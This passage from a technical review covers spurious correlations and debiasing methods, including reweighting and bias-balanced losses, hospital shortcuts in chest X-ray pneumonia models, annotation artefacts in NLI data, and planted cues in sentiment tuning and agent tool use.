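| Biased CelebA, 5% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 83.5% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| BAR | 68.5% | 62.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | – |

Estimated weights improved on standard training in all ten rows and were the best of the three methods in six. The gains were largest where conflicting images were rarest. On Biased CelebA, the other two methods sometimes did worse than standard training, and their results varied a lot between runs.

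The comparison with other methods depends partly on how Do and colleagues reproduced them. Ahn and colleagues trained PGD with random colour changes, which Do and colleagues left out because such changes can reduce a colour bias by themselves. This makes the weighting schemes easier to compare, but it tests PGD without a component its designers considered necessary. On BAR, Ahn and colleagues reported 63.2% for standard training, 64.4% for Learning from Failure and 65.4% for PGD. The two papers' figures for standard training differ by 5.3 points, almost twice the 2.8 points gained with the estimated weights.

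Published results for Learning from Failure vary even more. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, two papers that used fully connected networks reported 52.5% and 63.9%, while two that used convolutional networks reported 90.3% and 91.4%. Do and colleagues found a likely cause in batch normalisation, a standard layer that keeps the scale of a network's internal values steady. Without it, their biased classifier sometimes collapsed during training, with a loss in the hundreds on both aligned and conflicting images. The method then gave large weights to the aligned images too, which defeated its purpose.

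Surprisingly, in the last column (Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% conflicting images), estimated weights reached 45.8% accuracy, 9.3 points more than weights based on the true bias labels. Annealing may account for some of the difference. Another possible reason is that the estimated weights vary within a group, because some conflicting images are harder for the biased classifier than others, whereas weights from bias labels are the same for the whole group. A closer estimate of 1/p(u|b) therefore does not necessarily produce a more accurate network.

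### Does a weight of 200 remove the correlation?

Do and colleagues give a rule for choosing γ. If 99.5% of the images are aligned and 0.5% conflict, they expect the bias to disappear completely when each conflicting image counts about 200 times as much as an aligned one, since 0.995/0.005 = 199. In their Colored MNIST experiment, accuracy on conflicting test images was highest at γ = 200.

With ten colours, however, this weight does not make digit and colour independent. For a given colour, the usual digit has a total weight of 0.995 × 1 = 0.995, and the other nine digits together have 0.005 × 200 = 1. The usual digit therefore has a probability of about 0.5 given its colour, and each other digit about 0.056, whereas independence requires 0.1 for every digit. The colour still provides about 0.74 bits of information about the digit, compared with 3.26 bits before weighting.

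*Bias In, Bias Out?* gives the exact weights for C equally frequent classes and C attribute values, where ρ is the share of aligned images. An aligned image has weight 1/(Cρ), and a conflicting image has weight (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)). For C = 10 and ρ = 0.995, these weights are about 0.1 and 180, a ratio of 1,791. Do and colleagues' rule omits the factor C − 1, which is 1 for two classes but 9 for ten.

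| Dataset, bias-conflicting share | Ratio that balances aligned and conflicting images | Ratio that gives independence | Best γ in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 199 | 1,791 | 200 |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 99 | 891 | 100 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 19 | 171 | 20 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 199 | 1,791 | 2,000–5,000 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 99 | 891 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 19 | 171 | 500–5,000 |
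| Biased CelebA, 0.5% | 199 | 199 | 500 |

On Colored MNIST, the best γ matches the rule each time, so removing only part of the correlation worked best with estimated weights. Larger weights also reduce the effective sample size, a standard measure from survey statistics equal to the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. At a ratio of 1,791, the 300 conflicting images carry 90% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 370 images, compared with about 1,190 at a ratio of 200. Do and colleagues also found that accuracy on aligned test images fell steadily as γ increased.

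Fully removing the correlation is not harmful in itself. Weights from the bias labels, which have a ratio of about 1,791, reached 96.2% on Colored MNIST, slightly more than the estimated weights with γ = 200. Partial removal can do equally well. PGD also reached 96.2%, although for an ideal colour-only classifier its gradients would favour conflicting images by a factor of only roughly 270, assuming the last layer's inputs were of similar size for all images. On this dataset, any method that gives the conflicting images substantial influence seems to work, so the location of the best γ is weak evidence for the theory.

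On the other datasets, the best γ is above the balancing ratio. Do and colleagues explain that an imperfect biased classifier gives some conflicting images too high a probability, and so too low a weight. They say a larger clamp can offset this by raising the weights of other conflicting images.

### How long to train the biased classifier

The biased classifier is useful only while it relies on b. If it trains too long, it also learns u and gives conflicting images a high probability, so their weights become too small. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, Do and colleagues trained the biased classifier for between 2 and 80 passes through the data. Accuracy on conflicting images generally rose as the number of passes fell to about 10. With fewer passes than that, the biased classifier may not have learned colour reliably.

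With 5% conflicting images, even 10 passes were too many. By then the biased classifier reached about 90% accuracy on images with random colours, so it had clearly learned shape. One or two passes worked best. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% conflicting images, anything from 100 to 160 passes worked, because the objects are so hard to learn that the classifier hardly improved on them. The best number of passes for PGD also varied by dataset in their tests, from one on Colored MNIST to up to hundreds on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

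Do and colleagues acknowledge that the training time and γ are hard to set when the strength of the bias is unknown. In these comparisons they judged the settings by accuracy on test images without the training correlation. A developer who has no bias labels usually has no such images, and so may get worse results than those in the table, which shows what the method can reach with good settings.

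### The bias-balanced loss

Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, use the same probability, p(y|b), but add its logarithm to the network's outputs instead of weighting the examples. They start from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x, b) = p(x|y, b) p(y|b)/p(x|b)

They compare the training distribution with an ideal one in which all C classes are equally likely for every value of b, and assume that images of a given class and attribute look the same in both. The derivation has four steps:

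1. Write Bayes' rule once for each distribution and divide the first equation by the second.
2. The factor p(x|y, b) is the same in both, so it cancels.
3. In the ideal distribution p(y|b) is 1/C, so the ratio for class y is the training value of p(y|b) multiplied by terms that do not depend on y.
4. The training prediction is therefore proportional to the ideal prediction times p(y|b). In logarithms, this means adding log p(y|b) to the output for each class.

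Training adds log p(y|b) to the network's outputs before computing the loss, so the network learns only what colour does not already explain about the label. After training, the network predicts without this term and needs no bias label.

With a 99.5% correlation, the added term is −0.005 for the usual digit and about −7.5 for each of the others. An untrained network with equal outputs therefore gives the usual digit a probability of 0.995, the same as if it had learned the best colour rule. The aligned and conflicting images then produce gradients of about equal total size. Training with the bias-balanced loss starts from this balance, which standard training reaches only after the network has learned colour, so learning colour would not reduce the loss further.

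Do and colleagues compared this loss with their own weights when the bias labels were known. They also tried weighted sampling, which draws each image with probability proportional to its weight and on average has the same effect as weighting. The fourth method, Learning Not to Learn, trains a network to produce features from which a second network cannot predict b. The table gives results with 0.5% conflicting images.

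| | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Biased CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.2% | 28.0% | 77.4% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 80.1% | 28.1% | 76.6% |
| Weighted sampling | 96.2% | 31.0% | 78.5% |
| Weighted loss | 96.2% | 36.5% | 86.5% |
| Bias-balanced loss | 97.4% | 45.5% | 87.7% |

The bias-balanced loss was also best, or tied for best, on all three datasets with 1% and 5% conflicting images. Its advantage was largest on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where a network needs many images to learn the objects. Weighted sampling did well there early in training and then got worse, which Do and colleagues attribute to the network seeing the same few conflicting images repeatedly. The weighted loss kept improving, but slowly. Learning Not to Learn had almost no effect, perhaps because features that predict the class almost inevitably predict b too when the class and b are so strongly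 correlated.

Do and colleagues suggest that the bias-balanced loss performs better because it keeps the variety of the training data, does not make training unstable, and corrects the prediction for every class instead of only the labelled one. The size of the gradients may be another reason. Under weighting, an aligned image has 1/1,791 of the weight of a conflicting one throughout training, however badly the network classifies it. Under the bias-balanced loss, an aligned image also starts with little influence. But if the network's own output for a wrong digit exceeds its output for the correct digit by 7.5, the adjusted probability of the correct digit falls to about 0.5 and the image's influence rises about a hundredfold. The network can therefore still learn from aligned images when it makes a mistake about shape.

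The advantage did not always hold without bias labels. Do and colleagues also combined the bias-balanced loss with their biased classifier, using its clamped probabilities in place of p(y|b). With 0.5% conflicting images, this version scored 96.9% on Colored MNIST, compared with 95.6% for estimated weights, and was about level with them on Biased CelebA. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it scored 38.4%, compared with 45.8%. One possible reason is that the loss uses the biased classifier's probabilities for all ten classes, so any information about the objects in those probabilities helps during training but is missing when the network is used.

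Hong and Yang's own tests used known bias labels. On coloured digits, their bias-balanced loss raised accuracy from 79.5% to 93.9% at a correlation of 99.5%, and from 11.8% to 76.8% at 99.9%. A second loss, which pulls together the network's representations of images with the same class but different attributes, did better on the digits, reaching 94.5% at the 99.9% correlation. On photographs, the bias-balanced loss was sometimes better. When the class was sex and the non-class attribute was age, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 46.5% to 76.7%, compared with 61.7% for the second loss. On CelebA with heavy make-up as the class, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces only from 55.2% to 57.5%.

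### Later tests

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, add the logarithm of the group's frequency, log p(y, b), to the outputs. This differs from log p(y|b) by log p(b), which is the same for every class and so does not affect the predicted probabilities. The losses using these two terms are therefore identical if the frequencies are known. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss favours the classifier with the highest average accuracy over groups, provided each image has a single, identifiable value of b.

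They also interpret the added term as a margin. At a 99.5% correlation, the output for a conflicting digit has to exceed the output for the usual digit by ln 1,791 ≈ 7.5 before the two count equally in the loss. This is close to Nagarajan and colleagues' remedy for geometric skew. But Kini and colleagues' analysis implies that adding a constant to the outputs does not change the solution a linear classifier eventually converges to, so the benefit may fade if training continues long enough.

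To estimate the frequencies without bias labels, Liu and colleagues train a biased network alongside the main one. Their clearest comparison classifies face photographs by age, in a dataset where most young people are women and most old people are men. Learning from Failure, which uses the same two-network design but weights the images, reached 62.2% accuracy on the conflicting group. Replacing its weights with the added term raised this to 66.5%, and blending conflicting images with aligned images of the same class raised it further to 69.7%. The full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, about one point below group DRO, which needs bias labels for training.

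In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) also address the choice of settings. They first train a network, without any labels, to recognise altered versions of the same image. A linear classifier on top of this network then serves as the biased classifier. They use its predictions in place of b to calculate the added term and to sort the validation images into groups, so the method needs no bias labels at any stage. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% for standard training, and 86.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6%.

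The preliminary training alone did not produce these gains. On CelebA and Corrupted CIFAR-10, it gave little improvement over training from scratch when followed by ordinary cross-entropy, but a large improvement when followed by training with the added term. Results with the estimated attribute were close to those with true bias labels.

Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested what happens when some combinations of u and b never occur in training. Their photographs show a robot arm holding a coloured object, and the task is to name the object's shape. When each shape appeared in only half of the colours during training, standard training reached 47.7% on a test set with all combinations, group DRO 46.0%, and the loss of Liu and colleagues 45.0%. A network that classified every familiar combination correctly and every new one wrongly would have done at least as well. Tsirigotis and colleagues'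 method reached 80.5%, but they attribute this to the preliminary training, because the biased classifier did not identify the colours well.

The bias-balanced loss has become a standard baseline. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for comparing twelve methods on the same datasets, and the loss is one of the five that require bias labels.

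## Pneumonia in chest X-rays: when the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Hospitals' everyday work creates correlations similar to those that researchers deliberately built into the coloured digits and Waterbirds. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia.

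| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% | 63 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% | 47 |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 50 |

The class attribute u is the visible evidence of pneumonia in the lungs. The non-class attribute b is the hospital system, or more exactly, anything in the image that reveals it. In the pooled data from Mount Sinai and NIH, p(pneumonia) is 10.3%, while p(pneumonia | Mount Sinai) is 34.2% and p(pneumonia | NIH) is 1.2%. The odds ratio is about 43, compared with 15.4 for sex and hair colour in CelebA.

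Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of new NIH images and 99.98% of new Mount Sinai images. Much of its evidence came from the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Other parts of the image also revealed the hospital system, so cropping the corners would not have hidden it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

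### Performance inside and outside the training hospitals

The researchers then trained networks to detect pneumonia using data from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
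|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. A rule that scores patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate has an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set.

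The gain comes from comparisons between hospitals. About three quarters of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC have one patient from each hospital. The published figures imply that the network ranked about 98% of these pairs correctly, as did the rule that uses only the hospital. Some of this accuracy may reflect real differences between the patients. The network trained only on Mount Sinai data ranked about 89% of the same pairs correctly, even though it could not have learned the NIH pneumonia rate.

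At Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815, well below its pooled score but above the other two networks. The pooled test therefore overstated how well the network would do elsewhere, although pooling the data did not clearly make the network worse. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 score is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

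### Changing only the disease rates

To isolate the effect of the correlation, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had a 5% pneumonia rate overall, with equal rates for men and women. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below is calculated from the rates, and the last two are measurements.

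| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network, both hospitals pooled | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, p(u|b) equaled p(u), and the network did about equally well on the pooled data and at Indiana. As the rates moved apart in either direction, its pooled score rose and its Indiana score fell. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about ±0.09, so the consistent trend across the scores is better evidence than any single difference.

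These networks may have found the best solution for their training data. An X-ray alone does not settle a diagnosis of pneumonia, which also depends on the patient's symptoms, and software had extracted the labels from written reports. The hospital therefore adds information about the label, as colour does in the version of Colored MNIST with noisy labels.

### How the correlation arises

The correlation between hospital and diagnosis can arise without anyone making a mistake. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labeling standard was also looser at Mount Sinai than in the other two collections, because an image counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

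The same bias can arise within one hospital. Among Mount Sinai patients with portable X-rays, 41.1% of those on inpatient wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. A network developed for a single hospital may therefore still use the department where the X-ray was taken to predict pneumonia.

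### What a held-out test set can reveal

Zech and colleagues split the Mount Sinai and NIH images by patient, so no patient appeared in both training and test data. This prevents a network from scoring well by recognising patients, but p(u|b) is still the same in both sets, so a network can still improve its test score by using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

Reporting results separately for each hospital exposes the problem, as the drop from 0.931 to 0.805 and 0.733 shows. But this requires a bias label, so it works only for attributes that someone has thought to record. Testing at another hospital doesn't require such labels, because the scanners, markers and patients all change together.

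An external test cannot identify which difference between the hospitals lowered the score. The score also depends on how clear the new hospital's cases are and how accurate its labels are. An external test will also miss a correlation that exists in every hospital. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so drains accompany the diagnosis wherever that is standard treatment.

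### Mixing two sources on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by combining two collections in chosen proportions. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes a mixture in which 90% of the pneumonia images come from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The test set reverses these proportions. Standard training reached 89% accuracy on new images from the training mixture and 37% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%.

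Yang and colleagues included a much larger version, CXRMultisite, in their benchmark and kept pneumonia rare. Of its 338,134 training images, 299,089 show CheXpert patients without pneumonia and 574 show CheXpert patients with it. The table compares two networks, both trained without site labels, to a rule that predicts pneumonia for every MIMIC-CXR patient and no one else.

| | Standard training | Classes weighted equally | Site alone |
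|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 98.3% | 89.5% | 90% |
| Average over the two classes | 50.0% | 90.3% | 90% |
| Average over the four groups | 50.0% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% |

With standard training, the network classified every patient as healthy. Weighting the classes equally corrected that, but the new network's predictions matched the hospital almost exactly. Both networks had an AUC of about 0.93 on held-out images, so AUC alone would not have revealed either fault. The benchmark's summary tables give a worst-group accuracy of 50.1% for standard training, which cannot be right, because a network that never predicts pneumonia gets every pneumonia case wrong.

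Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, tested corrections on a third mixture, with most pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR and most healthy ones from NIH. They converted every image to the same file format so that the format could not reveal the source. Their method trains a deliberately biased network, uses its predictions to estimate each image's bias label, and then trains a second network with the bias-balanced loss. They also tested every network on PadChest, a Spanish collection not used in training. The table gives AUC.

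| Bias-aligned share and method | Bias-aligned images | Bias-conflicting images | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, standard training | 0.965 | 0.312 | 0.716 |
| 90%, Learning from Failure | 0.686 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| 90%, estimated bias labels | 0.768 | 0.858 | 0.900 |
| 90%, group DRO with true bias labels | 0.700 | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| 99%, standard training | 0.990 | 0.049 | 0.608 |
| 99%, Learning from Failure | 0.775 | 0.644 | 0.739 |
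| 99%, estimated bias labels | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.789 |
| 99%, group DRO with true bias labels | 0.743 | 0.852 | 0.899 |

With 99% bias-aligned images, standard training produced a network that almost always rated a healthy MIMIC-CXR patient as more likely to have pneumonia than an NIH patient who had it. All three corrections improved results on PadChest, so what the networks learned was useful beyond the two training sources. With 90% bias-aligned images, all three did better on conflicting images than on aligned ones. The corrections may have gone too far, or pneumonia may have been easier to recognise in the NIH images.

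The source of an image is also easier to learn than some other attributes. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues used sex as the non-class attribute and pneumothorax as the diagnosis, with eight aligned images for every conflicting one. This correlation is almost as strong as the 90% one, but when most of the patients with pneumothorax were men, standard training still reached an AUC of 0.772 on conflicting images, compared with 0.894 on aligned ones. The comparison with the pneumonia data is only approximate because the diseases differ. The researchers' method did not help when most of the patients with pneumothorax were men, but it raised the AUC on conflicting images from 0.761 to 0.817 when most were women.

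### Do benchmarks resemble real data?

*Towards Real-world Debiasing* describes a dataset's bias with two quantities, magnitude and prevalence. Each value of the attribute b, such as one hospital, has a magnitude, which measures how far the class frequencies among examples with that value differ from those in the whole dataset. The measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are the same. Prevalence is the share of all examples whose value of b has a magnitude above a chosen threshold.

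At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence is 1 in the standard benchmarks because every colour or background predicts a class. Prevalence is 0.08 for sex and skateboards in COCO, a large photograph collection, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk of reoffending in the COMPAS criminal justice data, so most examples in these two datasets are bias-neutral.

This difference affects methods that rely on a deliberately biased network. When few examples contain a predictive value of b, the biased network learns the class attribute u from the other examples. The method then gives those examples little weight because the network classifies them well, although they are the best source of information about u. On a version of Colored MNIST where only a few colours predicted a digit, Learning from Failure lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 63.3%. With no correlation between colour and digit, it lowered accuracy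 from 94.1% to 70.2%. A developer who uses it without knowing whether the data are biased therefore risks a considerable loss of accuracy.

*Towards Real-world Debiasing* proposes shuffling parts of each image before training the biased network, so that it cannot learn shapes. This restored accuracy to 93.2% on the uncorrelated digits. Shuffling may work less well for pneumonia, because a cloudy patch of lung can remain visible afterwards.

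Some real data have high prevalence, however. In the pooled data from Mount Sinai and NIH, the magnitudes are about 0.16 and 0.13, far below the 4.4 for each colour in Colored MNIST with a 99.5% correlation. But both exceed 0.1, so the prevalence is 1. The study does not test this combination of low magnitude and high prevalence, on the grounds that it does not exist. Mount Sinai's emergency department is closer to the study's description of real data. It accounts for 7% of the hospital's portable X-rays, and its pneumonia rate differs only moderately from that of the wards.

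### Attributes that nobody has listed

The benchmarks usually have one non-class attribute with known labels, but an X-ray can simultaneously reveal the hospital, the department, the scanner, the patient's sex and any medical devices. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark considers only one attribute at a time, so it would miss the shift in reliance that can occur in Multi-Color MNIST.

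*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, the 2021 study with the reversed test set, dealt with unrecorded attributes by using the border of the image in place of b. The border contains no lung, so it cannot show pneumonia, but it carries traces of the scanner and processing. The study weighted the images by how well the border predicted the diagnosis and trained a classifier whose internal representation had to be independent of the border. This raised test accuracy from 37% to 61%, while accuracy on the training mixture fell from 89% to 75%. The remaining gap suggests that the border did not capture everything that distinguished the two sources.

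*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a more automated search. A sparse autoencoder separates a network's internal values into many individual features and marks where each one appears in the X-rays. AI agents then score each feature from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clear shortcut). Their instructions list drains, electrodes, pacemakers, image borders, printed text and the patient's position as shortcuts. The agents can also flag other cues, but only if the autoencoder has isolated them.

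### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from large models already trained on X-rays and medical reports. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Sourget and colleagues in which six models trained on images and text all did better on X-rays with chest drains than on those without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues studied one of the six, MedCLIP, by keeping its image network fixed and training linear classifiers on the outputs of its successive layers.

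For pneumothorax in the NIH images, the final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. In the later layers, the network became more confident about patients with pneumothorax, whether or not they had a drain. Pedersen and colleagues see signs of a shortcut in these layers, but the network may have been recognising the disease. The results are also uncertain because the automatic labels missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

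The paper also reports a strong link between pneumothorax and scanner manufacturer in PadChest. Two manufacturers supplied almost equal numbers of training images, but 219 of the 248 images with pneumothorax came from Philips scanners. The test set had only four pneumothorax images from the other manufacturer, too few to measure whether the model relied on the scanner.

Editing the images gives more direct evidence. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a generative model that adds one abnormality to a normal X-ray. In every diagnostic model tested, the edit also changed the predicted probability of other conditions. For example, adding a lung mass to the image raised the predictions for all other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points in Ark+, a large pretrained model. Ark+ was still the model least affected in this way. Both large pretrained models tended to predict fluid in the lungs whichever abnormality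 was added, so the edits may have introduced something that looks like fluid.

Newer architectures do not remove the problem. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that single components of three vision transformers focused on annotations in the corners of most chest X-rays. In one model, the component did this in 79% of 200 NIH images, giving the corners about 35 times as much attention as the lungs. Attention to a marker is weaker evidence of bias than a changed prediction, because later layers may not use the information.

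### When the attribute carries medical information

A hospital's disease rate helps a doctor interpret an ambiguous X-ray, whereas the background of a bird photograph adds no information about the species once the bird itself is clear. Removing the hospital information can therefore lower accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the data. In the mixture of MIMIC-CXR and NIH images with 90% aligned examples, correction using estimated bias labels lowered the AUC on aligned images from 0.965 to 0.768. Yang and colleagues note that some users may want the highest overall accuracy regardless of such correlations, in which case correcting for them could cause more harm.

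If the local disease rate is known, a developer can keep it separate from the evidence in the image. Suppose a network that does not use the hospital gives odds of 3 to 1 for pneumonia, assuming that half of all patients have it. By Bayes' rule, multiplying these odds by the actual odds of pneumonia at each hospital gives a probability of 61% at Mount Sinai and 3.5% at NIH. The calculation is valid only if the image evidence means the same at both hospitals and both define pneumonia in the same way, but these two collections defined it differently. The calculation does make the hospital's contribution explicit, and a new hospital can substitute its own rate.

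Chest drains are a harder case because they carry medical information, but it comes too late to help with diagnosis. A network that detects drains may work at every hospital, but Zech and colleagues warn that it could miss a collapsed lung in emergency patients who do not have a drain yet. A better test for emergency use is to measure performance on patients without drains. In a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that Pedersen and colleagues cite, a network trained on the NIH images had an AUC of 0.940 for images with drains and 0.770 for images without.

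## Planted cues in text: sentiment classifiers and language models

The people who write training examples can also create a correlation. In natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, a model judges how a second sentence relates to a first. To build such datasets, researchers asked workers to write a second sentence for each of the three labels, given the first. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. Chance accuracy would be about 33%, but the classifier reached 67% on SNLI, an earlier dataset of the same kind, and 53% on MultiNLI. Workers had often used words such as "nobody" and "never" to write contradictions, so the wording alone revealed many of the labels. Researchers call these patterns annotation artefacts.

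Annotation artefacts arise by accident, but researchers can also plant a cue in text deliberately, as they did with the coloured digits.

### Restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted a cue by leaving reviews out of CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews. They scored sentiment from 0 (most negative) to 4 (most positive). The class attribute u is the opinion a review expresses, and the non-class attribute b is whether it mentions the restaurant's ambiance.

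| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions ambiance | Training | Test |
| Does not mention ambiance | Test | Training |

The filter produced 4,038 training examples, all bias-aligned, and 4,279 counter-examples for testing. If both sets came from the same pool, about 49% of that pool was bias-aligned, so there was probably little correlation before filtering. Africa and Mani used 2,019 of the training examples to fine-tune (further train) pretrained open language models. The models had to reply to each review with only a number.

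On the counter-examples, the models followed the link between ambiance and positive sentiment in 40.3% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Africa and Mani report this rate instead of accuracy. Following the cue on a counter-example always gives a wrong answer, so accuracy was at most about 60%, and it may have been lower because a model can ignore the cue and still give the wrong number.

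The rate probably overstates how much a typical model relied on the cue, because the average leaves out runs in which fine-tuning did not make the model rely on it, and some of the errors may be unrelated to ambiance. A mention of ambiance can also express an opinion, as in "lovely ambiance", so it is harder to separate from sentiment than a colour is from a digit.

Even so, 40% is low for a perfect correlation. Bahng and colleagues' networks were already close to chance on randomly coloured digits when 99.9% of the training images were bias-aligned. One likely reason for the difference is that a pretrained language model can already recognise sentiment. Networks pretrained on ImageNet similarly relied less on an animal's colour. Another likely reason is that ambiance separates high scores from low ones but not a 3 from a 4, so a model still has to use the rest of the review to predict the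 exact score. The experiment does not show how much each reason contributed.

### A cue for using a search tool

Language models increasingly act as agents that call tools, such as web search or code execution. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cue in the prompt can determine which tool an agent calls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 maths questions, which usually benefit from running Python code. Here u is what the question requires, and b is whether the prompt contains the cue.

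The model was trained with reinforcement learning, so there was no label for the right tool. It wrote eight responses to each question and received a reward of 1 for each correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training then made the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

In the main experiments, every factual question had the cue and no maths question did. Yang and colleagues then gave the trained model new maths questions, each with and without the cue, and compared how often it searched the web. Only the cue changed, so the difference directly measures how much the model relied on it. The researchers also varied the correlation between the cue and the question type. The cue in these tests was an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags. The last two columns give the increase in searches, in percentage points, on two sets of maths questions.

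| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Increase on DeepMath | Increase on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Reliance on the cue was strong at 80% and above and largely absent at 70% and below. The small increases in searching at 50% and 60% are close to those of a model trained without any cue, which searched 1.5 points more often on DeepMath and 1.8 on GSM8K when the cue was present.

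Yang and colleagues describe this as a threshold and leave open whether it holds for other cues and longer training. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact location of the drop is uncertain. The theory of linear classifiers explains why stronger correlation gives more reliance, but it predicts a gradual increase, not a threshold. In the four-point dataset, for example, the first training step gives b 0.4 times as much weight as u at a correlation of 70% and 0.6 times as much at 80%.

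### What carries over from supervised learning

The dependence between u and b has the same form here as in supervised learning, and adding conflicting examples again reduced reliance. However, a conflicting example corrects the two kinds of model differently. In supervised learning, a wrong prediction on such an example produces a large loss, whereas an agent that searches the web for a maths question can ignore the results, solve the problem and still receive the full reward.

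Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the fault for the same reason. With another cue, a line imitating a web index entry, the model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K questions, compared with 0.9% without it. Its accuracy barely differed, at 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without. With the answer-tag cue, however, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Here too, reliance depended on more than the correlation. Yang and colleagues also put code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, on all the maths questions and none of the factual ones. These cues produced no clear increase in Python calls on factual questions. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the maths questions. The researchers suggest that a model comes to rely on a cue for a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well.

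The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the code-related cues accompanied the factual questions instead, they increased searches on maths questions by at most 3.5 points. Both kinds of cue predicted the question type perfectly, so they were equally predictive in Hermann and colleagues' terms, but the link between a web-index entry and searching may have been easier for the pretrained model to learn. The experiments cannot show that skill with the tool was the deciding factor, because they covered only two tasks and one model, and factual and maths questions differ in many other ways.

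### Rewarding only necessary tool calls

Yang and colleagues added a tool-necessity reward to supervise the choice of tool. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether a competent model could answer the question without the tool. Each unnecessary call reduces the reward by 0.5, so two calls cancel the reward for a correct answer.

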